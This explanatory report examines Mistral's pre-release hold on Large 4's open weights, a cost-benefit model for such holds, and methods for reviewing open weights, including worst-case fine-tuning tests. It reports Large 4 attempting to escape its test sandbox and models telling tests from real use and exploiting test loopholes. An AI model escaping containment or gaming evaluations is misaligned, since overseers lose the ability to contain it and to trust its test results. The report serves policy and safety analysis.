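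Some of the preview's other results came from tasks closer to real attacks. Mistral said the preview solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 problems from security competitions, where contestants typically break into deliberately flawed systems. Gerke, in *Large 4*, reported the company's claim that the model solved 18 of 19 tasks within 40 minutes in a speed contest. GLM 5.2 came second with 16. Contest problems are tidier than a real company's network, but these results make it hard to argue that Large 4 is useful only for defence.

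Large 4 was not the strongest open model on the index, however. Mistral's own chart puts Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56% and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57%. By this measure, at least, the release did not give attackers a more capable model than those they could already download.

### Did the reviewers test the model that Mistral released?

The weights that Mistral published were not those of the preview, because the company had continued its reinforcement learning run. The extra training affected some scores far more than others:

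| Measure | Preview, 6 October | Released model, 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of malicious cyber requests | about 95% | 96.6% |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | 50% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 28% | 41% |

Mistral wrote of "massive improvements" in coding and defensive cybersecurity, but the model's Cyber Index score rose by only about a point. If the partners tested the preview, their findings on the skills in that index probably still applied to the released model. The jump on Terminal-Bench is more concerning, because an intruder inside a network does much of the work through a series of command-line steps. A model much better at this could be more useful in an attack even if it finds no more vulnerabilities than before.

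The time for testing the finished model may also have been short. Mistral said the improvements took three weeks of additional training. If those weeks began when the preview opened on 6 October, they ended around 27 October, leaving about two days for testing before publication. But Mistral may have copied the preview from the training run well before launch. If it did so in mid-September, for example, the extra training could have ended in early October, leaving about three weeks to test the final weights.

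Mistral could also have updated the partners' version as training went on, since a developer can replace the model behind an API without its users doing anything. There is no public account of whether it did. If the "expanded" cyber abilities came from separate training, the partners' version differed from both the preview and the release. Mistral could clear up much of this by publishing fingerprints of the files that the reviewers tested and of the one it released.

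### Unfinished training as a reason to wait

Mistral had a good commercial reason to hold the weights, apart from any security review. According to ITPro, it said on 6 October that the training run was "still in flight" and that it expected large, rapid improvements. The preview scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index, behind at least five Chinese open models. By waiting until the end of the month, Mistral could launch the downloadable version as the best open-weight model for coding.

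Mistral could have published the preview's weights on 6 October, although training was unfinished, and the improved ones later, much as it already planned to do with a major update that Journal du Net expected within two months. But with two releases in three weeks, customers would have had to install a trillion-parameter model and replace it almost at once, and many people would have first judged the model by its weaker version.

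This makes it hard to attribute the delay to the review. Mistral announced the release date when its partners were about to begin testing, so it chose the length of the wait before it had their results. It may have set aside three weeks because it expected the review to take that long. Or it may have known when the training run would reach a good stopping point and fitted the review into the time available. Both explanations are consistent with everything Mistral did in October, and both could be partly true.

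### The attempt to leave the test environment

On the day of the preview, Pierre Stock told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its testing environment. According to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models from China*, he said that this was expected and that Mistral had been able to prevent it. Laurence added that software had contained the attempts.

Such an environment, often called a sandbox, is isolated so that a model can run code without affecting anything outside it. Journal du Net reported that Mistral had built a system that could generate hundreds of thousands of sandboxes for training, and that the training problems included finding vulnerabilities. Getting around a restriction is sometimes the easiest way to complete a task in such training. A model that has practised finding security flaws may therefore look for them in its own sandbox, so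 it is believable that Mistral expected this.

Neither report explains what the model did. A request to a blocked website would be minor, while an attempt to exploit a flaw in the sandbox software would be much more serious. It is also unclear how often the behaviour occurred and which version was involved. Stock was speaking at the launch, so Mistral must have learned of the behaviour from earlier tests, not from the outside review.

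The episode is relevant to the release because Mistral's software contained the model, whereas a company that downloads Large 4 and lets it run commands has to set up its own sandbox. Some companies will do this badly. Cybernews noted that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose most advanced models had behaved similarly in testing, had restricted access to their most cyber-capable systems. Mistral went ahead and published the weights three weeks later. That may have been reasonable if the attempts were crude, but Stock's description is too brief for outsiders to judge.

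### Mistral's case for publishing

Mistral argues that defenders need a capable model that nobody else can restrict. Guillaume Lample, its chief science officer, told Journal du Net that customers had complained that they couldn't use closed models for defence because they had little or no access to them. According to Computertrends, the company also argued that a provider's refusals can block legitimate research into vulnerabilities, and that losing access to a model during an incident can itself be a security risk.

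Good evidence supports part of this. The closed models scored near zero on CyberGym-E2E-AA, which tests a task that defenders perform, and Hugging Face had turned to open-weight models after the safeguards on closed ones hindered its investigation. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June also showed that customers can lose a model overnight for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

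The same evidence is a weaker argument for giving the weights to everyone. During the hold, Mistral gave vetted security teams a less restricted model through a private API. It could have continued to do so after October and supplied the weights under contract to customers who needed to run the model on their own machines. That would have met much of the need Lample described, although smaller organisations might have struggled to get approved, and a customer's copy could still have leaked.

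Stock wants the technology to be available to anyone. "I'm not comfortable living in a world in which open weights do not exist," he said when Mistral published the model, according to CNA. He accepts that once a model is out, "it's impossible to contain access". Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has dismissed American AI executives' warnings about existential risk as self-serving. Mistral has commercial interests too, since its open weights are a large part of what sets it apart from those executives' companies.

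## What reasons support waiting, and when do they fail?

Developers have three main reasons to hold weights back for a review. Published weights can't be recalled, so information about a model is most useful before release. The review may find a problem that the developer can fix. Defenders can also use the time to patch their systems. Each reason can justify a hold but fails under fairly common conditions.

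### Learning before an irreversible step

A developer can't recall published weights, so a test result can change or stop the release only if it arrives before publication. A later result can still help the developer warn people and build a better model next time.

Waiting also keeps both choices open, since a developer that holds its weights today can still publish them next month. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open while learning more.

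Taken alone, this argument would justify waiting forever, because there is always more to learn about a model. It supports a hold only if the developer expects to learn something during the wait that could change its decision. Tests can provide such information, and so can a monitored API, which shows the developer how people try to misuse the model. A developer that will release the weights on a fixed date regardless of what it finds gets no option value from waiting and benefits only from the problems it fixes in the meantime.

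### When is a review worth the delay?

A review has to prevent more harm than the delay costs. Waiting T weeks is better than releasing now when

p · d · f · (1 − s) · L > c · T

The letters stand for:

- p: the chance that the model has a serious problem
- d: the chance that the review finds the problem, if there is one
- f: the share of the harm that a fix removes
- s: the share of the harm that would happen anyway through other models
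- L: the harm the problem would cause, in the same units as c
- c: the cost of each week of delay

The left side is the expected harm that the review prevents. It is a product, so one very low factor can make a hold pointless. Even an excellent review achieves little if nobody can fix the problem it finds, or if the model adds nothing to what attackers already have.

The term (1 − s) · L is the marginal risk of the release, the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. Damage that a criminal could have done with last month's open model counts towards s.

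Suppose, using invented numbers, that p = 0.05, d = 0.5, f = 0.6, L = 1,000, c = 1 and T = 3. Then p · d · f · L is 15, so the expected gain from the review is 15(1 − s), against a cost of 3. The hold is worthwhile only if s is below 0.8, meaning that less than 80% of the harm would happen anyway.

Changing one or two of the invented numbers can change the answer completely:

| Change to the example | Expected gain | Cost | The hold pays if |
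|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15(1 − s) | 3 | s is below 0.80 |
| API access cuts c to 0.25 | 15(1 − s) | 0.75 | s is below 0.95 |
| The fix removes only 5% of the harm | 1.25(1 − s) | 3 | Never |
| Both of these changes | 1.25(1 − s) | 0.75 | s is below 0.40 |
| The review takes 12 weeks and finds no more | 15(1 − s) | 12 | s is below 0.20 |

### Fixes that survive a download

If a review finds that a model gives dangerous help and the developer only adds more refusal training, f is close to zero, because people who download the weights can undo that training. In the example, even if no other model could cause any of the harm, f has to be above 0.12 for the hold to be worthwhile. Refusal training might raise f above 0.12 for careless or impulsive misuse, but probably not for a planned attack.

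Fixes to the files last much longer. If someone has tampered with the weights or added harmful code to the package, the developer can replace it with a clean copy before anyone downloads it. That removes nearly all of the harm, and s is close to zero because other models don't contain the same tampering. A short hold to check the files is therefore easy to justify, even for a model that is no more capable than its rivals.

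Dangerous abilities are harder to remove. The developer could retrain the model without the data behind them, but a three-week hold is too short to retrain a model that took two months to train. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the company's July 2026 statement on open weights that research on "modular training strategies" may offer promising ways to make open-weight models safer. If such a method let developers leave a dangerous ability out of the published weights for good, f would rise and holds would become more useful.

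API access doesn't change f, but it lowers c because most customers can start using the model straight away. The delay still affects people who need their own copy, some of whom want to save money. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the financial company Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. But Revolut did this with models it could already get, and a company waiting for a new model can keep using the old ones, so in a week's delay it loses only the new model's advantage over them for that week. The delay matters more to an organisation that can't send its data to an outside server and has no adequate open model yet.

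### What the formula leaves out

The biggest omission is the option to cancel. The formula counts only the harm that a fix removes, but a developer can also decide not to publish at all. That prevents all of the harm the release would have added, at the price of everything useful the open model would have done. If V is the value of that lost use, the expected gain from a hold whose review could end in cancellation is

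p · d · [(1 − s) · L − V].

In the invented example, suppose s is 0.5 and V is 100, or about two years of use at 1 a week. The gain is then 0.05 × 0.5 × (500 − 100) = 10, which is more than the 3 lost by waiting. The hold is worthwhile even if no fix works, but only if the developer really would cancel the release. It therefore matters that Mistral never said whether a bad result could have stopped the release of Large 4. If refusal training was the only available fix and cancelling was not an option, testing the model's abilities could do very little to reduce deliberate misuse.

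The formula also treats d as fixed, although a longer review should find more. With s at 0.5, an extra week in the example is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of finding the problem by about 7 percentage points. The first weeks of testing may well do that, but the tenth probably won't, so the developer should stop at some point.

Delay hurts the developer and its customers, but most of the harm it could prevent would fall on people who have never used the model. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to wait too little, even without commercial pressure.

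Finally, nobody can measure p or L well, especially for rare disasters. Two careful people could disagree about L by a factor of a hundred. The formula is therefore more useful for finding where they disagree than for calculating whether a particular hold was right.

### Time for defenders to patch

Defenders can benefit from a hold even if the review finds nothing wrong with the model. A model that is good at finding software flaws will often find the same ones for a defender as for an attacker. If defenders get it first, they can report the flaws, software makers can write patches and users can install them before attackers have their own copies. If each week of this head start prevents harm worth v, the condition for waiting becomes

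p · d · f · (1 − s) · L + v · T > c · T.

When v is larger than c, waiting is worthwhile even if the review contributes nothing. It stops being worthwhile once defenders have patched most of what they can find.

Defenders get this benefit only if they can use the model during the hold. They could use Large 4, because Mistral opened the preview to its API customers and gave selected partners a less restricted version. Attackers could use the preview too, but only through an API that Mistral monitored. Defenders also have to spend the hold looking for flaws in software that other people depend on. A security firm that runs the model through its own benchmark, as Booz Allen did, learns how well the model performs but doesn't fix any flaws. Three weeks is also short for this work. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and many users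 install patches late.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how long defenders usually have before open models match the cyber skills of closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) quotes AISI's conclusion that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before these abilities become available without the same safeguards.

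A three-week hold on the first open model to reach a given level would lengthen a window of four to seven months by roughly 10% to 17%, a modest but real gain. A hold on the next model to reach that level would add almost nothing, because attackers would already have the first.

### "Comparable weights are already public"

This objection is in effect that s is high. It is often right, but the usual evidence for it, the lag between open and closed models, needs careful interpretation.

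Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be higher than that of the model it was compared with. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

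Epoch says the true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models to themselves, so the comparison leaves those out.

Epoch's estimate also stops before the release of Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's strongest model. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter on AI models, argued that Kimi K3 had narrowed a gap of six to nine months to about three to five. The gap looks wider for serious hacking. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart tested how far the model could get in exploiting 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. It did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. It also helped with offensive work without refusing, so an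 attacker would have had no refusals to remove.

For a particular release, s depends on how the model compares with weights that people can already download, not with closed models. The lag is useful mainly for forecasting when someone else will publish an equivalent. Suppose a developer is holding a model as good as the best closed ones, and its release would cause harm spread evenly over two years. If another developer publishes an equivalent after four months, the remaining 20 months of harm would happen anyway, so s is 20/24, or about 0.83. If it takes six months, s is 0.75. The limit of 0.8 in the invented example falls between these figures, so the choice between Epoch's two estimates would determine whether the hold was worthwhile.

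Large 4 trailed at least two Chinese open models on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, and news.at reports that Mistral's documentation also puts Chinese open models ahead on general ability. For cyberattacks, s was therefore probably high, and holding Large 4 back probably prevented little harm from them. But Large 4 could still have been the best open model for one dangerous task despite its lower average score, and only a direct comparison on that task would show whether it was.

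Another reply to the objection is that if every developer skips its review because similar models are available, the number of unreviewed models grows, and each one becomes a reason to skip the next review. A year of such releases adds a lot of risk, even if each adds only a little. The Centre for Future Generations complains that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. That is a good reason for a common rule, but it doesn't increase the benefit of one developer's hold.

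### Defenders lose a tool

The best evidence for this objection comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The company wanted to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried leading models behind commercial APIs, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and could have come from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days and kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on the company's systems.

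Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, according to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July. The weights would still have come out in time after a three-week hold, but a one-month hold would have delayed them until 16 July, the day Hugging Face published its account. Access through Z.ai's API would not have been a full substitute, because Hugging Face would have had to send the attacker's data and its own credentials to an outside company.

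Hugging Face could have tried an older open model instead, such as Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had published in April, though it is hard to know whether that would have been good enough. This objection and the previous one are in tension. If older open models are nearly as good as the new one, a hold keeps little from either defenders or attackers. If the new model is much better, a hold keeps more from both. Critics of a hold therefore can't fully claim both that the model adds nothing for attackers and that defenders badly need it, unless they can show that it helps defenders in some way that it doesn't help attackers. Supporters likewise can't fully claim both that the model would greatly help attackers and that defenders can easily do without it, unless they can show that it helps attackers in some way that it doesn't help defenders.

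An attacker can use a jailbroken closed model or a stolen account, while a defender usually has to follow the provider's rules. Hugging Face noted that no usage policy bound the attacker. It added that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it advised companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident. A company that follows this advice already has a model when it is attacked, so a few weeks' delay to the newest one should rarely matter much.

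### Delay concentrates power

During a hold, one company controls a model that it has promised to everyone. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, makes the general case against such control. Its signatories argue that if a handful of closed models dominate, one failure could affect many users, competition will suffer and a few companies will control a technology that everyone depends on. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that open models make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information and services.

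These arguments are strong against keeping models closed permanently, but much weaker against a three-week delay after which everyone gets the weights. Cato also argues mainly against government restriction, not a developer's own decision to wait. Still, even a short hold creates some inequality. Mistral chose which security firms got a less restricted version of Large 4, and those firms could learn to use it before their competitors. During the hold, only Mistral could sell access to the model. A developer in that position may lose very little by waiting, or even gain from it, while most of the harm falls on customers who need their own copies.

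The danger grows if the hold has no end date, because a model held indefinitely is effectively closed. Setting a release date avoids that, but it can make the review pointless if the developer will publish whatever the tests show. It is better to set a decision date, when the developer either publishes the weights or explains why it needs more time and how much.

Some critics think the focus on open weights is a mistake. Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who blogs as antirez, thinks AI could be very dangerous but calls open weights the mildest of its risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading AI company while it is testing a new model. The Hugging Face attack supports his view, since OpenAI's agents carried it out using at least one unreleased model. Holding back open weights would not have prevented it. The attack is a reason for closed developers to control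 their tests better, but it doesn't settle whether Mistral or Z.ai should review a model before publishing it.

### How much proof should publication require?

An early copy of the July letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, lists 25 signatories, including Mistral, Meta and Hugging Face. By 3 August there were more than 270, among them OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that policymakers should not prohibit open models or restrict them prematurely, and that protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms".

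This does not rule out a voluntary hold. The signatories support evaluation and red-teaming, and Mistral held back Large 4 less than three months after it signed. But the signatories expect much of the safety work to happen after publication, when many outside researchers can examine the model and find its weaknesses. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation similarly argued to Cybernews that when everyone can see a vulnerability, people can also fix it.

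Fixing a model after release works well for flaws that hurt its users, who want the repaired version, but badly for abilities that help attackers, who will keep the old one. Open-source software is a misleading comparison because a software patch protects everyone who installs it, whereas an updated model protects nobody from an attacker still running the old copy.

Amodei replied to the letter within days. He said Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights, and argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about attackers. He agreed that open models widen access and give customers more control, but rejected the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to build and that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He said the opposite was at least as likely. He proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models for cyber,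 biological and alignment risks before release, with an exemption for less capable ones. He wrote that the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

Amodei's proposal would make holds mandatory, and the test would come earlier than Mistral's did. The rule would cover closed models too, so a developer whose model met the capability threshold would have to pass the test before selling API access, not just before publishing the weights. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if open ones faced more obstacles, although the same tests would apply to its own. Many of the letter's signatories have the opposite interest. Nvidia, for example, sells the processors that open models run on.

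The Centre for Future Generations had proposed a stricter standard a year earlier, in *Beyond the Binary*. Under its tiered approach, developers would open a model only as far as they had shown it to be safe, and publish the weights only with credible evidence that they could reduce the risks effectively. The Centre suggests that government AI institutes set the risk thresholds and testing methods for now, because formal international standards take too long. It also recommends tools such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that support each precise claim about a system's safety with evidence. It considers waiting for clear proof of harm a mistake that could have serious consequences.

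The three positions differ most when a review is inconclusive. Under the letter's standard, the developer should probably publish because nobody has demonstrated a harm, while under the tiered approach it should withhold the weights until safety is demonstrated. Amodei wants testing to settle the matter but does not say what result would be good enough. Developers also cannot test every way a downloader might modify a model, so if the tiered approach sets too high a standard of proof, no capable model will ever meet it.

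The right standard may depend on the type of harm. With cyberattacks, evidence tends to appear fairly quickly, and defenders can often patch the flaw that an attacker used. Amodei worries most about biology. He fears that a capable model could quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years to deploy even in the best case. Waiting for a demonstrated harm would be far more dangerous with biology, so an inconclusive result on biological risk is a much better reason to extend a hold than one on hacking.

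## What would a security review of weights have to test?

A security review has to estimate what people could do with a model after they download its weights, including people who change it first. The Centre for Future Generations found in July 2025 that the industry had no common standard for deciding when to publish advanced models. Since then several developers and researchers have described how they would carry out parts of a review. Put together, their methods suggest eight steps:

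1. Name the attackers and the harms that the review covers.
2. Fix the results that would stop or delay publication.
3. Measure the model's dangerous abilities with its guardrails removed.
4. Measure them again after a simulated attacker has trained the model further.
5. Compare the results with models that people can already download.
6. Check the files for tampering.
7. Decide whether to publish, restrict or withhold the weights.
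8. Record the decision and the evidence for it.

Steps 3 and 4 are worst-case testing.

### Attackers and harms

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts potential attackers into four groups. Ordinary users don't modify the weights and rely on tools and jailbreaks that others have published. Skilled developers can retrain a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it more thoroughly and build software around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to those of the model's developer.

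A review has to assume a skilled attacker, even if the main concern is ordinary users, who are far more numerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards. But as Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered copy, which ordinary users can then download and run.

The usual list of harms includes cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and large-scale manipulation. Loss of control, where a model acts against its operators' wishes, also seems worth testing for, because Large 4 tried to go beyond its test environment and everyone who downloads the model has to contain it without Mistral's help. Developers disagree about whether to include loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that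 publishing weights makes it worse.

### Thresholds before results

A threshold is a test result that the developer agrees in advance would stop or delay publication. Tse and colleagues argue that thresholds should be set at a lower level of ability for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can filter requests and ban abusers.

The framework also considers how well society could withstand the harm, so the same model could be acceptable one year and not another. It recommends weighing all these factors together in a single judgement. That is sensible for choosing a threshold but not for applying one, because a developer eager to publish can adjust its judgement after seeing the results. It is safer to turn the judgement into numbers before testing. For example, a developer could commit to withholding the weights if a retrained version of the model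 beats most biologists at fixing failed experiments.

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which is an interested party because it publishes the open-weight GLM models.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways for a developer to measure dangerous abilities: automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Uplift trials give the most direct evidence of harm, but they take time and are hard to fit into a hold of a few weeks.

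OpenAI mainly used automated tests for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it had delayed in July 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with expert knowledge, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could do a lot of further training on the model but could not build one like it from scratch.

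The team first trained a version of the model to comply with harmful requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero with little or no loss of general ability. For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialised material, including practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, its weakest area. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are contests to break into a flawed system and find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

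OpenAI compared the results with its own closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The paper and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) report these results for the retrained models:

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, level with the other open models |
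| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Fixing errors in published lab protocols (108 questions) | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing errors in 52 unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, above the other open models |
| Professional capture the flag | Hard contest problems in hacking | None | Three points below o3 |
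| Cyber ranges | Multi-step attacks on five simulated networks | None | 0% without hints, the same as o3 |

The expert baseline depends heavily on how OpenAI calculates it. Experts scored 80% on Tacit Knowledge when OpenAI took their most common answer to each question. An individual expert needed only 63% to do better than four-fifths of the others, and every model in the comparison passed that mark. The same result therefore looks reassuring or worrying depending on the baseline, so a developer should choose the baseline before it sees the scores.

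In cybersecurity the extra training made little difference. The original model never refused a request in these tests, so removing refusals gained nothing. The model failed mostly for reasons such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. OpenAI tried several other ways to improve its performance, but none added more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once. That could be practical for someone looking for flaws in a program on their own computer, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

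The paper says models solved some of the cyber ranges with hints, while the model card says none did. This may be because the paper covers a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the card covers the released one.

### Who checked OpenAI's work?

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. According to OpenAI's model card, SecureBio also used longer tasks and manual red-teaming, and found the retrained model less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall.

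SecureBio also reviewed the method, along with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They read an early draft and unpublished details of the training, and questioned its developers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as urgent. For example, it added training data and a new test, and replaced an outdated virology test. It declined to rerun every test with software that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little gain. It also kept ProtocolQA in its threshold, although a reviewer had suggested dropping it.

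OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made the final judgement, concluding that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity even after the extra training. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological threats. That threshold was within reach, since OpenAI had recently treated its own ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

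OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would advance what open models could do in biology. It first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when other companies released them partway through the review. On most of the tests, an existing open model scored at or near the level of the released version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

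This comparison was stricter than necessary in one respect, because OpenAI retrained its own model but not the other three. It therefore probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those three and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But OpenAI had no numerical threshold for a "significant" advance. It had defined High beforehand, but it decided how much marginal risk was acceptable only after measuring it.

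### What has changed since the gpt-oss study

The cybersecurity results have gone out of date fastest. OpenAI used the Cybench contest problems to decide when to stop training its hacking model, and Mistral says the preview of Large 4 solved nearly all of them. Once models solve nearly every problem, a test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a very dangerous one. Low scores on the harder tests reassured OpenAI in August 2025, but a reviewer now needs new tests and a new list of comparison models. Wallace and colleagues expected this, and warned that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

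Their general method has gained support. Tse and colleagues call tests under adversarial retraining necessary before an open-weight release. They explain that ordinary tests only give a lower limit on a model's worst-case capabilities, while tests on a deliberately modified model come closer to the upper limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls for analysing the potential harms of malicious fine-tuning, but cautions that nobody yet knows how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

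One reason is that attackers can use other models. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that help from stronger models improved open models' performance on chemical weapons tasks, and predicts that such gains will increase. The worst case for published weights can therefore get worse after the review, even though the weights stay the same.

Testing has also become harder. Tse and colleagues note that the most capable models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A low score may therefore reflect how a model behaves when tested rather than what it can do.

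### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

In July 2026 Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, released two open-weight models, Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* bases release decisions on whether the model is safe and whether the "ecosystem" is ready. The ecosystem is the organisations and researchers who would have to defend against misuse, and they are ready if they can patch their systems early, detect attacks in progress and use AI to strengthen their defences.

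Thinking Machines' own tests of the models covered weapons of mass destruction, hacking, general misuse, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Four outside organisations also had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules on model behaviour, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested weapons and cyber abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran its tests of dangerous abilities on them.

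The company found that the compliant versions gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models give, and the outside testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines also based most of its answer about the ecosystem on that conclusion, because defenders were already dealing with open models at least as capable as its own. This is a fair argument for a model behind the frontier, but it doesn't help decide whether defenders are ready for a more capable one. The company accepts that its approach will have to change as its models improve.

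Thinking Machines describes less demanding tests than OpenAI does. It describes removing refusals (step 3) but not training the model to become better at dangerous tasks (step 4). Step 4 seems especially relevant to Inkling, because Thinking Machines built the model for customers to adapt and sells a service, Tinker, for doing so.

Outsiders also have few results to examine. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives no scores for weapons or hacking tests, though it shows how the model handled harmful requests as shipped. Inkling scored 78% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a safety test, against 71% for GLM-5.2, 36% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96% for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. Like Mistral's refusal rate, these scores can't show what happens after someone removes the refusals. The programmer Simon Willison said the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American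 AI labs. The card mentions external testing, but Thinking Machines named the testers and what they tested only in its later account, after releasing both models.

### Staged release as part of the review

Thinking Machines wants each step of a staged release to depend on the evidence. Between offering the model through an API and offering the weights for download, it would add a step in which users retrain the model for their own needs on the company's servers, while the company keeps the weights, monitors use and cuts off abusers. This step carries more risk than an ordinary API but less than a download.

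The company used little of this sequence for Inkling. It published the weights on 15 July, the same day the model became available on Tinker. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was previewing Inkling-Small and would release its weights after testing. The weights followed on 30 July. This probably counts as a two-week hold, although "testing" is a very vague description of a security review.

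A separate review of the smaller model made sense because it is easier to use. Its compressed version runs on one Nvidia B300 processor, while the larger model's needs four. The smaller model also scored slightly higher than the larger one on some coding tests and lower on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, at 72%. But the safety section of Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) repeats the earlier card almost word for word, so readers can't tell what the company learned in those two weeks.

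Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in more stages. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners evaluated the model first, and broader access and an API came later. Z.ai cited the risk of misuse and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. The account comes partly from Z.ai's own staff and doesn't include the partners' findings.

### Does filtering the training data survive retraining?

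If worst-case testing finds a dangerous ability, more refusal training won't fix it. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that attackers can undo such safeguards by training a model on fewer than 100 examples. A more promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered their models' training data to remove biology text that could help with weapons. The filtered models did worse on questions about biological threats but kept their general abilities, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial training on 300 million tokens. This was a large improvement over refusal training, which attackers can undo in a few hundred steps.

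It was still cheap to reverse. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such training run would cost about $50 in rented computing. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable training material and knows how to use it. Some attackers would find the material and knowledge harder to obtain than the money.

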